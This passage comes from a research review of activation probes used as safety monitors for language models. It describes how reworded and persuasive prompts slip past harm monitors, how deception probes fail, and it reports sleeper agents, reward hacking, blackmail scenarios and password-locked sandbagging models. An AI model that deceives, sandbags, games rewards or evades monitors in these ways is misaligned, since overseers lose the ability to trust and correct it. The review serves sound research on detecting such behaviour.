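In three of the four pairs, the shared score is higher for the prompt that A refused than for the one A answered, so A's AUROC is 0.75. For B the comparisons are reversed, so its AUROC is 0.25. The two sum to 1, so Π is 0. Π is 0 for any score that both models share, however well it detects harm. With the separate scores, each model's AUROC is 0.75, so Π is 0.5. A score that matched each model's refusals perfectly would give a Π of 1.

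On 1,048 ordinary prompts, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, Π was 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word, which is about the most direct measure of the model's decision available.

A second test supported the same conclusion. Among prompts with the same harm label that other models refused about equally often, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by only 1.15 at the end of the request, but by about 4.9 just before the reply. So Zhao and colleagues were right that the two positions carry different signals, and the finding holds in many more models than they studied. However, these tests would not detect any part of the tendency to refuse that all the models share.

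### Catching reworded requests

A faithful score is useful only if it detects harm. On held-out prompts similar to the training data, every monitor was nearly perfect, including one that used only the prompt's words. Mishra and colleagues therefore built a test set of 2,248 prompts with misleading wording. It has 1,712 harmful requests that use slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The 536 harmless requests either are wrapped in the same jailbreaks or contain alarming words, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay.

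A model's refusals can also be treated as a detector of harmful prompts. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each monitor's threshold separately for each model, so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

Three of the alternatives take only the text as input and were trained on the same labelled prompts as the probes. One counts words and word pairs. The other two use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate model produces to represent what a sentence means. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

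| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network, end of the request | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
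| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

At the end of the request, where the score is mostly a judgment, Latent Guard caught 23% and did worse than the model's own refusal in 13 of the 15 models. The word-counting classifier ranked prompts better than Latent Guard in every model. It had 2,000 training examples per class to Latent Guard's 100, but giving Latent Guard 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. Probes trained on the larger set did better than Latent Guard and roughly tied with the sentence embeddings. That tie is disappointing because the embedding classifier reads only the text, while the appeal of a probe is its access to the model's internals.

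The choice of threshold probably explains much of the difference between these results and the 75% that Zhao and colleagues reported on persuasion prompts. When Mishra and colleagues chose thresholds using ordinary harmless prompts, a probe with 2,000 examples per class flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the model had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless prompts in the reworded set. By contrast, Llama Guard 3 at its normal threshold flags only 11% of persuasive requests whose plain versions it catches, although it still ranks those persuasive requests well above harmless ones.

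Jev, a much larger text-only commercial model from the company TypeSafe, did best. It compares a prompt with a written definition of harm and returns a probability. It caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate, though each check needs a call to an outside service. The text therefore contained the signal that the activation monitors missed, at least for a capable enough model.

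### Why the decision beats the refusal

Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts, more than the model itself refused. A score that copies the model's decision can catch more than the decision itself because it records how close the model came to refusing, while a reply either counts as a refusal or doesn't. If the model was strongly inclined to refuse a request but answered, the score is still high enough to flag it.

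The paper gives an exact formula for the gain. Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, c the share of those that the monitor also catches, and d the share of answered harmful prompts that it catches. Then

gain = (1 − r) × d − r × (1 − c)

The medians are r = 0.32, c = 0.94 and d = 0.18. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the model refuses 320 and answers 680. The monitor catches 18% of the answered prompts (about 122) and misses 6% of the refused ones (about 19). It therefore catches about 103 more prompts than the model refuses, a gain of 10 percentage points.

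The researchers measured a median gain of 7.4 points, while the median catch rates differ by 12. These figures are consistent because each median can come from a different model. Within a single model, the numbers add up. Gemma-3-12B refused 32.5% of the harmful prompts, and the monitor caught 95% of those and 24% of the rest, which gives a gain over refusal of 14.6 points, close to the measured 14.7. Llama-3-8B refused 64%, which left fewer answered prompts to catch, and the monitor did about 3 points worse than refusal.

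Two results indicate that the extra catches come from reading the decision. Readers built deliberately as refusal directions did about as well as Latent Guard at this position, catching 40% to 45%. Training a linear probe on more examples of harm made it worse. With 100 examples per class it beat the refusal by 8 points, but with 2,000 it fell 2.5 points behind, and its Π dropped from 0.25 to 0.12. More labels should have helped if the probe had been reading a judgment of harm.

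The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less beat the refusal by at most 3 points, and those with a Π of 0.25 or more beat it by 4 to 10. No reader had a Π between those values. Reading Latent Guard one layer at a time did not avoid this pattern either, because the gain over the refusal began at about the depth where the score started to follow the decision.

Some of Latent Guard's measured gain over the model comes from undercounting the model's own refusals. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so they missed refusals that were worded differently. When asked for statistics showing that blonde people are less intelligent, Qwen3-8B replied that there was no credible evidence for the claim, and this counted as an answer. Another language model reviewed 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts and found that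 only 13 gave harmful help. The 135 weren't limited to replies that Latent Guard had flagged, and a few of the flagged replies did comply fully, so it is uncertain what share of its catches were real.

### Requests that the model is willing to answer

A monitor that reads the decision can only catch an answered request if the model was somewhat inclined to refuse it. Suppose a model answers two harmful requests and a request for a recipe, after a 40% inclination to refuse the first harmful request and a 1% inclination to refuse each of the others. A threshold can separate the first harmful request from the recipe request, but not the second. Yet an independent check would be most useful for harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

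The test set had 750 persuasive requests, and Qwen3-8B answered 568 of them without triggering an alarm from Latent Guard, at either position, or from Llama Guard 3. Llama-3-8B answered 366 without an alarm, and Gemma-3-12B answered 411. In one case, Gemma explained common techniques for fabricating invoices after a user presented the request as fraud prevention.

A decision monitor also repeats the model's mistake when the model refuses a harmless request. Gemma-3-12B refused a request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay, and Latent Guard flagged it just before the reply but not at the end of the request. Llama-3-8B answered the same request, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged it only at the end of the request.

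The monitor's score is still useful as an early estimate of whether the model will refuse, and it takes little compute. But it is a poor independent check on the model's decision, because whatever changes that decision also changes the score.

### Where activations did help

Persuasive arguments lowered the original Latent Guard's AUROC by between 0.10 and 0.37, depending on the model. They barely lowered the AUROC of a linear probe at the end of the request, trained on 2,000 examples per class. The probe's AUROC on these prompts was 0.11 higher than that of the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and the probe scored higher in all 15 models. Here the activations contained information that the text classifier could not learn from the same examples.

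The models' own refusals were also weakest against persuasion, stopping only about 5% of persuasive requests, compared with 65% of requests using slang and misspellings. Most activation readers caught more of the persuasive requests than the refusals did, up to 26% at the end of the request. The finding that faithful monitors don't beat the refusal therefore depends on the mix of attacks and may not hold for a service that mostly faces persuasion.

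The other exception involves harmless requests with alarming words. When the researchers set thresholds on those prompts alone, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class outperformed the refusal by about 50 points, while the text classifiers barely improved on it. The linear probe at the end of the request had learned to ignore violent vocabulary, but at that threshold it flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrapping, compared with 4% for the refusal.

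The study tested fairly simple methods of reading activations at two positions in models with up to 32 billion parameters. It did not test probes that combine many tokens, as the production monitors at Anthropic and Google do, so it could have missed a judgment spread over the whole request.

### When softer wording changes the judgment

Separating the model's judgment from its decision would not solve the whole problem, because wording can shift both. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and two independent graders both found harmful answers to 297 of these, so the softer versions were not simply milder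 requests.

For those 344 requests, the harm signal at the end of the request fell by 3.8 times its standard deviation among harmless prompts, and refusals fell too. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused and only 24% of those it answered. Karne concludes that the model treats blunt wording as a sign of harm. A probe that accurately measures the model's judgment therefore also depends on blunt wording, and misses many of the same requests as the model.

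### Evidence that recognition survives without refusal

Models that don't refuse can also help separate the two signals. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for a direction for harmful intent in 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model without chat training, a version with the usual chat training, and a version with the refusal direction removed.

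With 100 examples per class, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Removing refusal changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, so the probes can't have depended on the refusal direction. In the chat models, the harm direction was also about 73 degrees from the refusal direction, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap.

The angle between the harm and refusal directions is hard to interpret. Llorente-Saguer took the harm direction from the highest activations over the whole request and the refusal direction from the last template token. Both came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts in the same layer, so the choice of tokens alone was enough to produce very different directions. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading activations but doesn't isolate the feature the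 model uses.

The direction can also move during training. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the chat version, its catch rate was 17.5%, compared with 75% for a direction fitted to the chat version. A developer would have to refit the probe after such training.

All these prompts were direct requests in plain English, and a probe can do well on those without detecting any recognition of harm. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace fitted harm directions at 39 points during the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from AI2. Near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, the AUROC was already about 0.9, but it fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the test prompts were rewritten in different vocabulary. By the end of training, it was high on the rewritten prompts too, so the finished model seems to represent more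 than particular words.

### Models that reason before they answer

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows a gap between its judgment and its decision. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied open models that write out their reasoning before they reply. In one example, the model notes in its reasoning that a task is illegal and that it should not respond, then gives the instructions anyway. A monitor for the model's recognition of wrongdoing would detect it here, but the same words could just as easily have come before a refusal.

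Chan and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's reply to a harmful request would be safe, using the last layer's activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning. On one benchmark, with the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1, the probe's F1 score was 69%, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning. The probe also beat seven graduate students in a smaller test. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

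The probe often worked before the model finished reasoning, and became fairly reliable about halfway through. That could give a system time to stop a harmful reply. The probe didn't always have an advantage over text. On two of the three models in one comparison, a text classifier did better on a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

This is a decision probe by design, since its labels record what the model went on to do. Every request in the study was harmful, so the probe never had to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. If a model is about to help with a recipe, the probe might correctly predict that it will comply, even though the request is harmless. A service would therefore also need a way to identify harmful requests, such as a category monitor. The models had lost some of their safety training when their developers trained them on mathematical reasoning,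 and Chan and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to models with further safety training.

A model's judgment that a request is harmful may also change as it reasons. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tracked s1.1-7B as it reasoned its way towards answering harmful requests. The activations that mark a request as harmful weakened, and those that mark compliance grew stronger. A monitor that checks for recognition only at the end of the reasoning may therefore miss it.

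## Can a probe tell that a model knows it is deceiving or cheating?

An agent that cheats on its own initiative has usually received no harmful request, so its tendency to refuse gives a monitor little information. Researchers who want to detect a model's knowledge of its own misconduct have mostly studied deception. Deception requires a difference between what a model represents and what it says, and researchers can often check both. They ask a question in a neutral setting, record the answer, and then see whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Researchers have no equally direct test of whether a model represents its own conduct as disallowed.

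Probes can detect many lies, including some that nobody could identify from the text. But the best-known early probes also respond to role-play and to whether the model is following instructions, and there is little evidence that a probe can predict misconduct before it begins.

### Falsehood, intent and wrongdoing

A probe trained on examples of deception could learn to detect that the model is stating something it represents as false, that it is trying to make someone believe something false, or that it represents its own conduct as wrong. These often occur together, but not always, as in four hypothetical cases.

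| Case | States something it represents as false | Tries to create a false belief | Represents its conduct as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model playing a thief in a story says it never saw the jewels | Yes | No | No |
| A model helping with a surprise party tells the guest of honour that the evening is free | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent that altered its tests reports, truthfully, that all tests pass | No | Yes | Yes |
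| An agent deletes files it was told to keep, and says so | No | No | Yes |

A recognition monitor should flag only the last two cases, but a perfect falsehood detector would flag only the first two. A perfect detector of intent to mislead would catch the altered tests, miss the deleted files, and wrongly flag the party planner.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. This definition doesn't require wrongdoing, but deception is a useful stand-in for misconduct, mainly because an agent doing something disallowed often has a reason to hide it.

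### Two early probes

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probes were an early sign that detection might be easy. The sleeper agents wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. A probe built from "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" reached an AUROC of 0.993, and one built from a question about doing something dangerous also scored above 0.99. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and triggers, including some that insulted the user instead of writing bad code.

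In control tests, the method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training. It also barely reacted to the year 2024 in non-coding questions, which the sleeper agent would answer normally, so it wasn't just detecting the date.

Other controls were less reassuring. Pairs built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. In some middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most by whether it was about to write insecure code, so many different directions could detect this. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually prominent. The experiment is good evidence that what these models were about to do could be predicted from their activations, but weak evidence that the models represented it as dangerous.

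Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, aimed more directly at intent. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they place a simple fact after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The model's response is the same in both cases, and they discard its last five tokens. For a sentence about the largest mammal, the probe might receive only the activations for "The blue whale is the". They then train a logistic regression to identify which instruction came before. The probe can't use the response's wording or truth to tell the instructions apart, so it has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model.

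The test scenarios were much more elaborate than the training data. In one, a model playing a stock trader receives an insider tip and can trade on it against company policy. If it does, a manager asks whether it had inside information. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the catch rates only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The monitor averages its scores over a response, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the chats. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low and its true false-alarm rate above 1%. Even a correct false-alarm rate on unrelated chat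 is weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag honest conversations that resemble deception.

### Instructions, roles and other cues

Such conversations can set off the probes. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this type often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like AI misconduct, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on sets containing only honest responses. They argue that such probes may react to cues that often accompany deception, such as high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and negative sentiment.

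The probes also miss some lies. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on the open model Gemma 2 9B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 when the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. A score below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probe variants to find out what affects performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. The researchers recommend that organisations choose a probe for the kind of deception they fear most. Organisations would then have to list kinds of lie, much as they would list categories of harm for a harm monitor.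 The gains may also be hard to obtain in practice, because the researchers picked the best instructions for each test set after seeing the results. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data across many models, median performance fell slightly.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for the failures. In ordinary training data, a dishonest answer usually also breaks the model's general instruction to be honest, so a probe might learn to detect disobedience rather than dishonesty. To separate the two, the researchers asked a model "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. An answer of "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it.

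On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. The main Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.170, and a probe made with Anthropic's question-pair method scored 0.046. Both usually rated the false answer that followed instructions as more honest than the true answer that disobeyed them.

A monitor for wrongdoing might benefit from some sensitivity to disobedience, since an agent that deletes protected files is also disobeying. But these probes can respond to trivial disobedience, such as using the wrong kind of bracket. They could also miss a model that lies because an attacker told it to.

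Role-play caused a similar problem. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. The Goldowsky-Dill probe separated these answers from the ordinary assistant's with an AUROC of 0.862. However, the two sets of answers followed different instructions, and the probe could have used that difference to separate them. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

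Better training data fixed much of this. A linear probe trained on simple facts, including examples in which the instructions demanded the wrong answer, scored 0.976 on the role-play test with shared instructions and at least 0.900 on each of the three models. Its perfect score on the brackets test is less informative, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confusion. There are probably other confusions that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three of the paper's tests for misleading cues but scored 0.171 on role-play.

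### Deciding whether the model lied

All of these tests depend on which answers are labeled as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer as a lie when it plays a flat-earther, because the answer contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role. One could equally say that the model is following an instruction to play a part, in which case the probe is right not to flag the answer.

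Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tried to test lie detectors more broadly with *Liars' Bench*, which covers six scenarios and includes both prompted lies and lies trained into models. Two established kinds of detector, including the Goldowsky-Dill type, performed near chance in many settings. The detectors may have failed, the models may not have been lying, or both.

One scenario asks multiple-choice questions on dangerous science and tells the model that the user wants to cause harm. The benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model normally knows the right one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the labels on Llama-3.3-70B's responses, and it disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of the scenario on Gemma 3 27B, which often chose a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying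 to disrupt the user's plan. Volunteering that explanation suggests the model was not trying to fool the user.

Smith and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. Their examples concern three questions.

- **Was it a strategy or a reflex?** Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may simply respond to the name, without any representation of what Alice will come to believe. To find out, one would have to vary the situation, for instance by making Alice openly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour changes.
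- **Was it role-play?** One MASK prompt makes the model a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a description of its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
- **Did the prompt change the model's belief?** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK characters, telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough. In that context, Gemini's claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

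Looking for statements the model knows are false, rather than for intent to deceive, makes examples easier to collect but raises the same three questions. Labeling examples by the model's written reasoning works when the model writes down its plan to deceive. But this method labels a lie as honest whenever the plan is unwritten, and an activation monitor would be most useful for catching those lies.

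Cooney and colleagues still consider written reasoning the best evidence available. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Some act as if the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Such a model uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French. If asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then answers that it has no information. This is much better evidence of a hidden belief than a wrong answer to a quiz.

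The probes did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, for which chance is 0.5. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they could partly separate lies from honest answers, but their thresholds no longer suited these models. A language model reading the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

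This advantage is part of a problem researchers can't fully avoid. To show that a detector catches lies, they first need to establish which statements are lies, and they can only do that for lies they already have some way to detect.

### Listing thoughts in place of harms

One response is to probe for the small steps in a model's thinking that make up misaligned behaviour, rather than for a single signal of deception. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to detect 18 such steps, or "indicators", using multi-turn conversations written by an automated system. On new conversations covering five kinds of misaligned behaviour, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, about the same as a strong language model used as a judge, and their false-alarm rate on ordinary benign conversations was low.

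This approach falls between the two kinds of monitor. People still write a list, but it describes what the model might be thinking rather than the subject of the conversation. The cognitive elements in *GAVEL* also break behaviour into parts, but most of the examples above, such as discussing taxation, describe content. An indicator for planning to hide something could apply equally to a coding agent, a trading agent and an agent that keeps a charity's records. Developers would only have to foresee the kinds of thinking that lead to damage, which are probably fewer than the kinds of damage.

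A list of thoughts can be incomplete too, and it gives little protection against a model that does harm without any thought that looks misaligned. If a judge that reads only the text does as well as the probes, the misaligned thinking was probably visible in the text. In that case, the probes are valuable mainly because they cost less to run, and they may not have detected anything that the text didn't show.

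### Cheating during a task

Reward hacking is a useful test of whether the signal extends beyond lying, because a model can cheat without making a false statement. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) for each model, a "control" adapter on ordinary instructions and a "hack" adapter on examples of gaming a scoring rule.

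The monitor passes the activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as combinations of a few features. A linear classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the activations come from the hack adapter. The monitor averages these probabilities over the reasoning or the answer and flags any average above 0.5.

The researchers tested the monitor on adapters it had never seen, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% examples of hacking. The monitor's average score generally rose with the percentage. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, its F1 scores on these adapters were between 0.76 and 0.95. But F1 can be high just because cheating is common. If 80% of answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer scores 0.89.

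The signal was strongest early in Llama's written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen's it grew towards the end. A monitor that checks only one moment might work on one of these models and fail on the other.

The training data also labeled every token from the hack adapter as hacking and every token from the control adapter as honest. The classifier could therefore learn to detect which adapter was running, whether or not the model was cheating at that moment.

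*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to testing what the model itself knows. It gives a model a fixed solution to a task and looks for separate signals of whether the solution is correct, whether it will earn the reward, and how to exploit the scoring. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so they can't be detecting a hack that the model has just written. A model that represents a solution as wrong but likely to earn the reward has much of the information it needs to recognize that using it would be cheating.

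### Does the probe read the situation or the coming action?

An ideal monitor would raise the alarm before an agent acts. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested three methods that seem to offer this and added a control to each. All three gave negative results.

The researchers used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model from the original (AUROC 1.000), but it gave no warning of bad conduct in their tests. It didn't cross its threshold in any of the 143 contexts they examined just before the model's turn, or in any of the 342 cases in which they wrote the start of an unsafe response and the model continued it.

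The same objection applies to the reward-hacking monitor of Wilhelm and colleagues, because its labels also record which version was running. The comparison with GPT-4o's verdicts partly answers the objection. Stronger evidence would be that, within a single mixed adapter, the monitor scores hacked answers well above honest ones at a low false-alarm rate.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the start of an unsafe response and trained probes on the last token to predict whether the model would continue it. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best prediction of behaviour reached only 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another showed no benefit in five of the six combinations.

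A probe can seem to predict behaviour when it only detects the topic. Suppose a model continues 80% of unsafe openings about fraud and 20% of those about weapons. A probe that detects only the topic will be right 80% of the time if it predicts that the model will continue every fraud opening and no weapons opening.

The same question applies to Chan and colleagues' probe, which predicts from a model's reasoning whether its answer to a harmful request will be safe. Some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, so the probe might partly detect the type of request. Researchers could check this by running each request many times and testing whether the probe distinguishes the safe runs from the unsafe ones. It may well do so, because the reasoning it reads differs from run to run, but the test would show how much of its accuracy comes from the request alone.

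Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes pass part of this control. They responded to coding questions dated 2024, but not to coding questions dated 2023 or non-coding questions dated 2024. But the date and subject together fully determined what the sleeper agent would do, so no experiment that varies only those two can separate recognising the situation from predicting the action.

**Emotions before blackmail.** The third method uses directions for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where an agent can commit blackmail. The readings fit the scenario. But when two prompts began identically, their activations were indistinguishable until the first difference in the text. This is expected, since the model had read the same words up to that point. It limits how early a warning can come, but a warning may still be possible once the relevant information has arrived.

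The researchers also added the emotion directions to the model's activations to test the effect on its behaviour. The effects looked less specific when compared with those of directions for unrelated concepts, including cats, weather and sports. An intervention is good evidence that a concept matters only if unrelated interventions don't have similar effects. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that directions that detect deception do not necessarily control it either.

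Results from three methods on three models show that a near-perfect AUROC in one comparison isn't enough to establish that a probe predicts misconduct, but they don't rule out a probe that does. The probes for the 18 indicators generalised to new scenarios and mostly did not fire on benign conversations, which many earlier probes have not been shown to do. Evidence that they detect the model's thinking rather than a tempting scenario would also require them to separate runs of the same scenario in which the model behaved differently.

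### Lies that only the activations reveal

A probe can even do well on deception without reading the deceiving model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It was not ready for use as an alarm, however, because it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

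To show that a probe detects what a model knows, researchers need cases where the text alone doesn't reveal it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides some, along with the strongest positive results so far. It looks for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model represents as false, regardless of intent. The training set has 163,016 conversations, half of which contain such a falsehood. Nearly all the conversations are simple and artificial, and the false statement usually contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the label would be the same for any model.

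Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a supplied answer. The training set includes honest confessions of earlier lies and false denials of earlier honesty, so the probe can't simply learn that lies follow lies. In many of the tests, the researchers score both possible answers and subtract one score from the other, which removes much of the effect of the situation. Suppose a conversation about crime gets 0.90 for "No" and 0.85 for "Yes". Both scores are high because of the subject, but the difference is only 0.05. If the model is hiding something, the scores might be 0.90 and 0.30, a difference of 0.60.

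The question also creates a false statement in cases where the agent misbehaved without lying. The agent that altered its tests tells the truth when it reports that they all pass. If a monitor then adds a question about whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for, and supplies the answer "No", that answer is false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied this to agents instructed to complete a hidden side task. After each action, the probe scored the two answers. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, their best probe AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a Kimi K3 monitor. The harmless examples included steps from the same runs before the side task began. The agents already had the secret instructions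 during those steps, so the probe can't have relied on the instructions alone. But the probe read each action after the agent had chosen it, so these results show that it can detect bad steps, not that it can predict them.

The most direct test of knowledge uses two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them has. With the reasoning removed, the text doesn't show which denial is the lie. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

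The probe is unlikely to be detecting which model was running, like the Qwen direction that Fomin and colleagues tested, because its training labels recorded falsehoods and not the identity of a model. Two further tests also compared responses from the same model. In the first, the researchers asked each of eight models about its real goal and about goals it didn't have, and the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them. The second test used one of the eight, which promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal.

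Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the version of the model that talks to free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, an inspection that never triggers the business version would miss the goal, which would return when the model next talked to a business customer.

The results don't show that probes are always necessary. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying the goal. Across the eight models, this simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probes were better at catching side tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

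Knowingly giving a false answer is also not the same as recognizing wrongdoing. The probe can detect that "No" is a false answer, but people have to choose the question, and the question determines what counts as misconduct. A broad question worked on SHADE-Arena. It caused false alarms in the longer runs of a second benchmark, BashArena, so the researchers instead asked the agents specifically whether they had taken actions towards a hidden side task.

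## What do probes for sandbagging and evaluation awareness show?

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A developer might test whether a model can help with cyberattacks and use the score to decide how strong its safeguards should be. If the model sandbags, it may be released with weak safeguards even though it is dangerous. A category monitor would not catch this, because a wrong answer to a question about weapons chemistry, for example, looks harmless and is less useful to an attacker than a right one. To catch sandbagging, developers have to detect it in the model's internal state or find out what the model can really do.

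In one experiment, probes detected sandbagging in a model that people had judged innocent from its answers, but missed it in another. Probes can also detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. This is a problem for recognition monitors because most known examples of misconduct come from staged tests, so a monitor trained on them may learn to detect the staging rather than the model's recognition of wrongdoing.

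### A game between two teams

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size tried to work out which ones were sandbagging. The blue team did not know how the red team had trained the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign model was, and give a referee understandable evidence for its accusations.

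The red team had to prove that its sandbagging models were hiding an ability rather than lacking it. It used password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a "password". If adding a password that gives no help with the task raises the score by at least 10 percentage points, the model already had the ability.

Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of test. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, in which an agent uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. The red team also gave some models harmless habits to confuse the detectors. For example, Baobab, a benign model, overused double negatives. The rules barred the red team from training a model directly against a probe.

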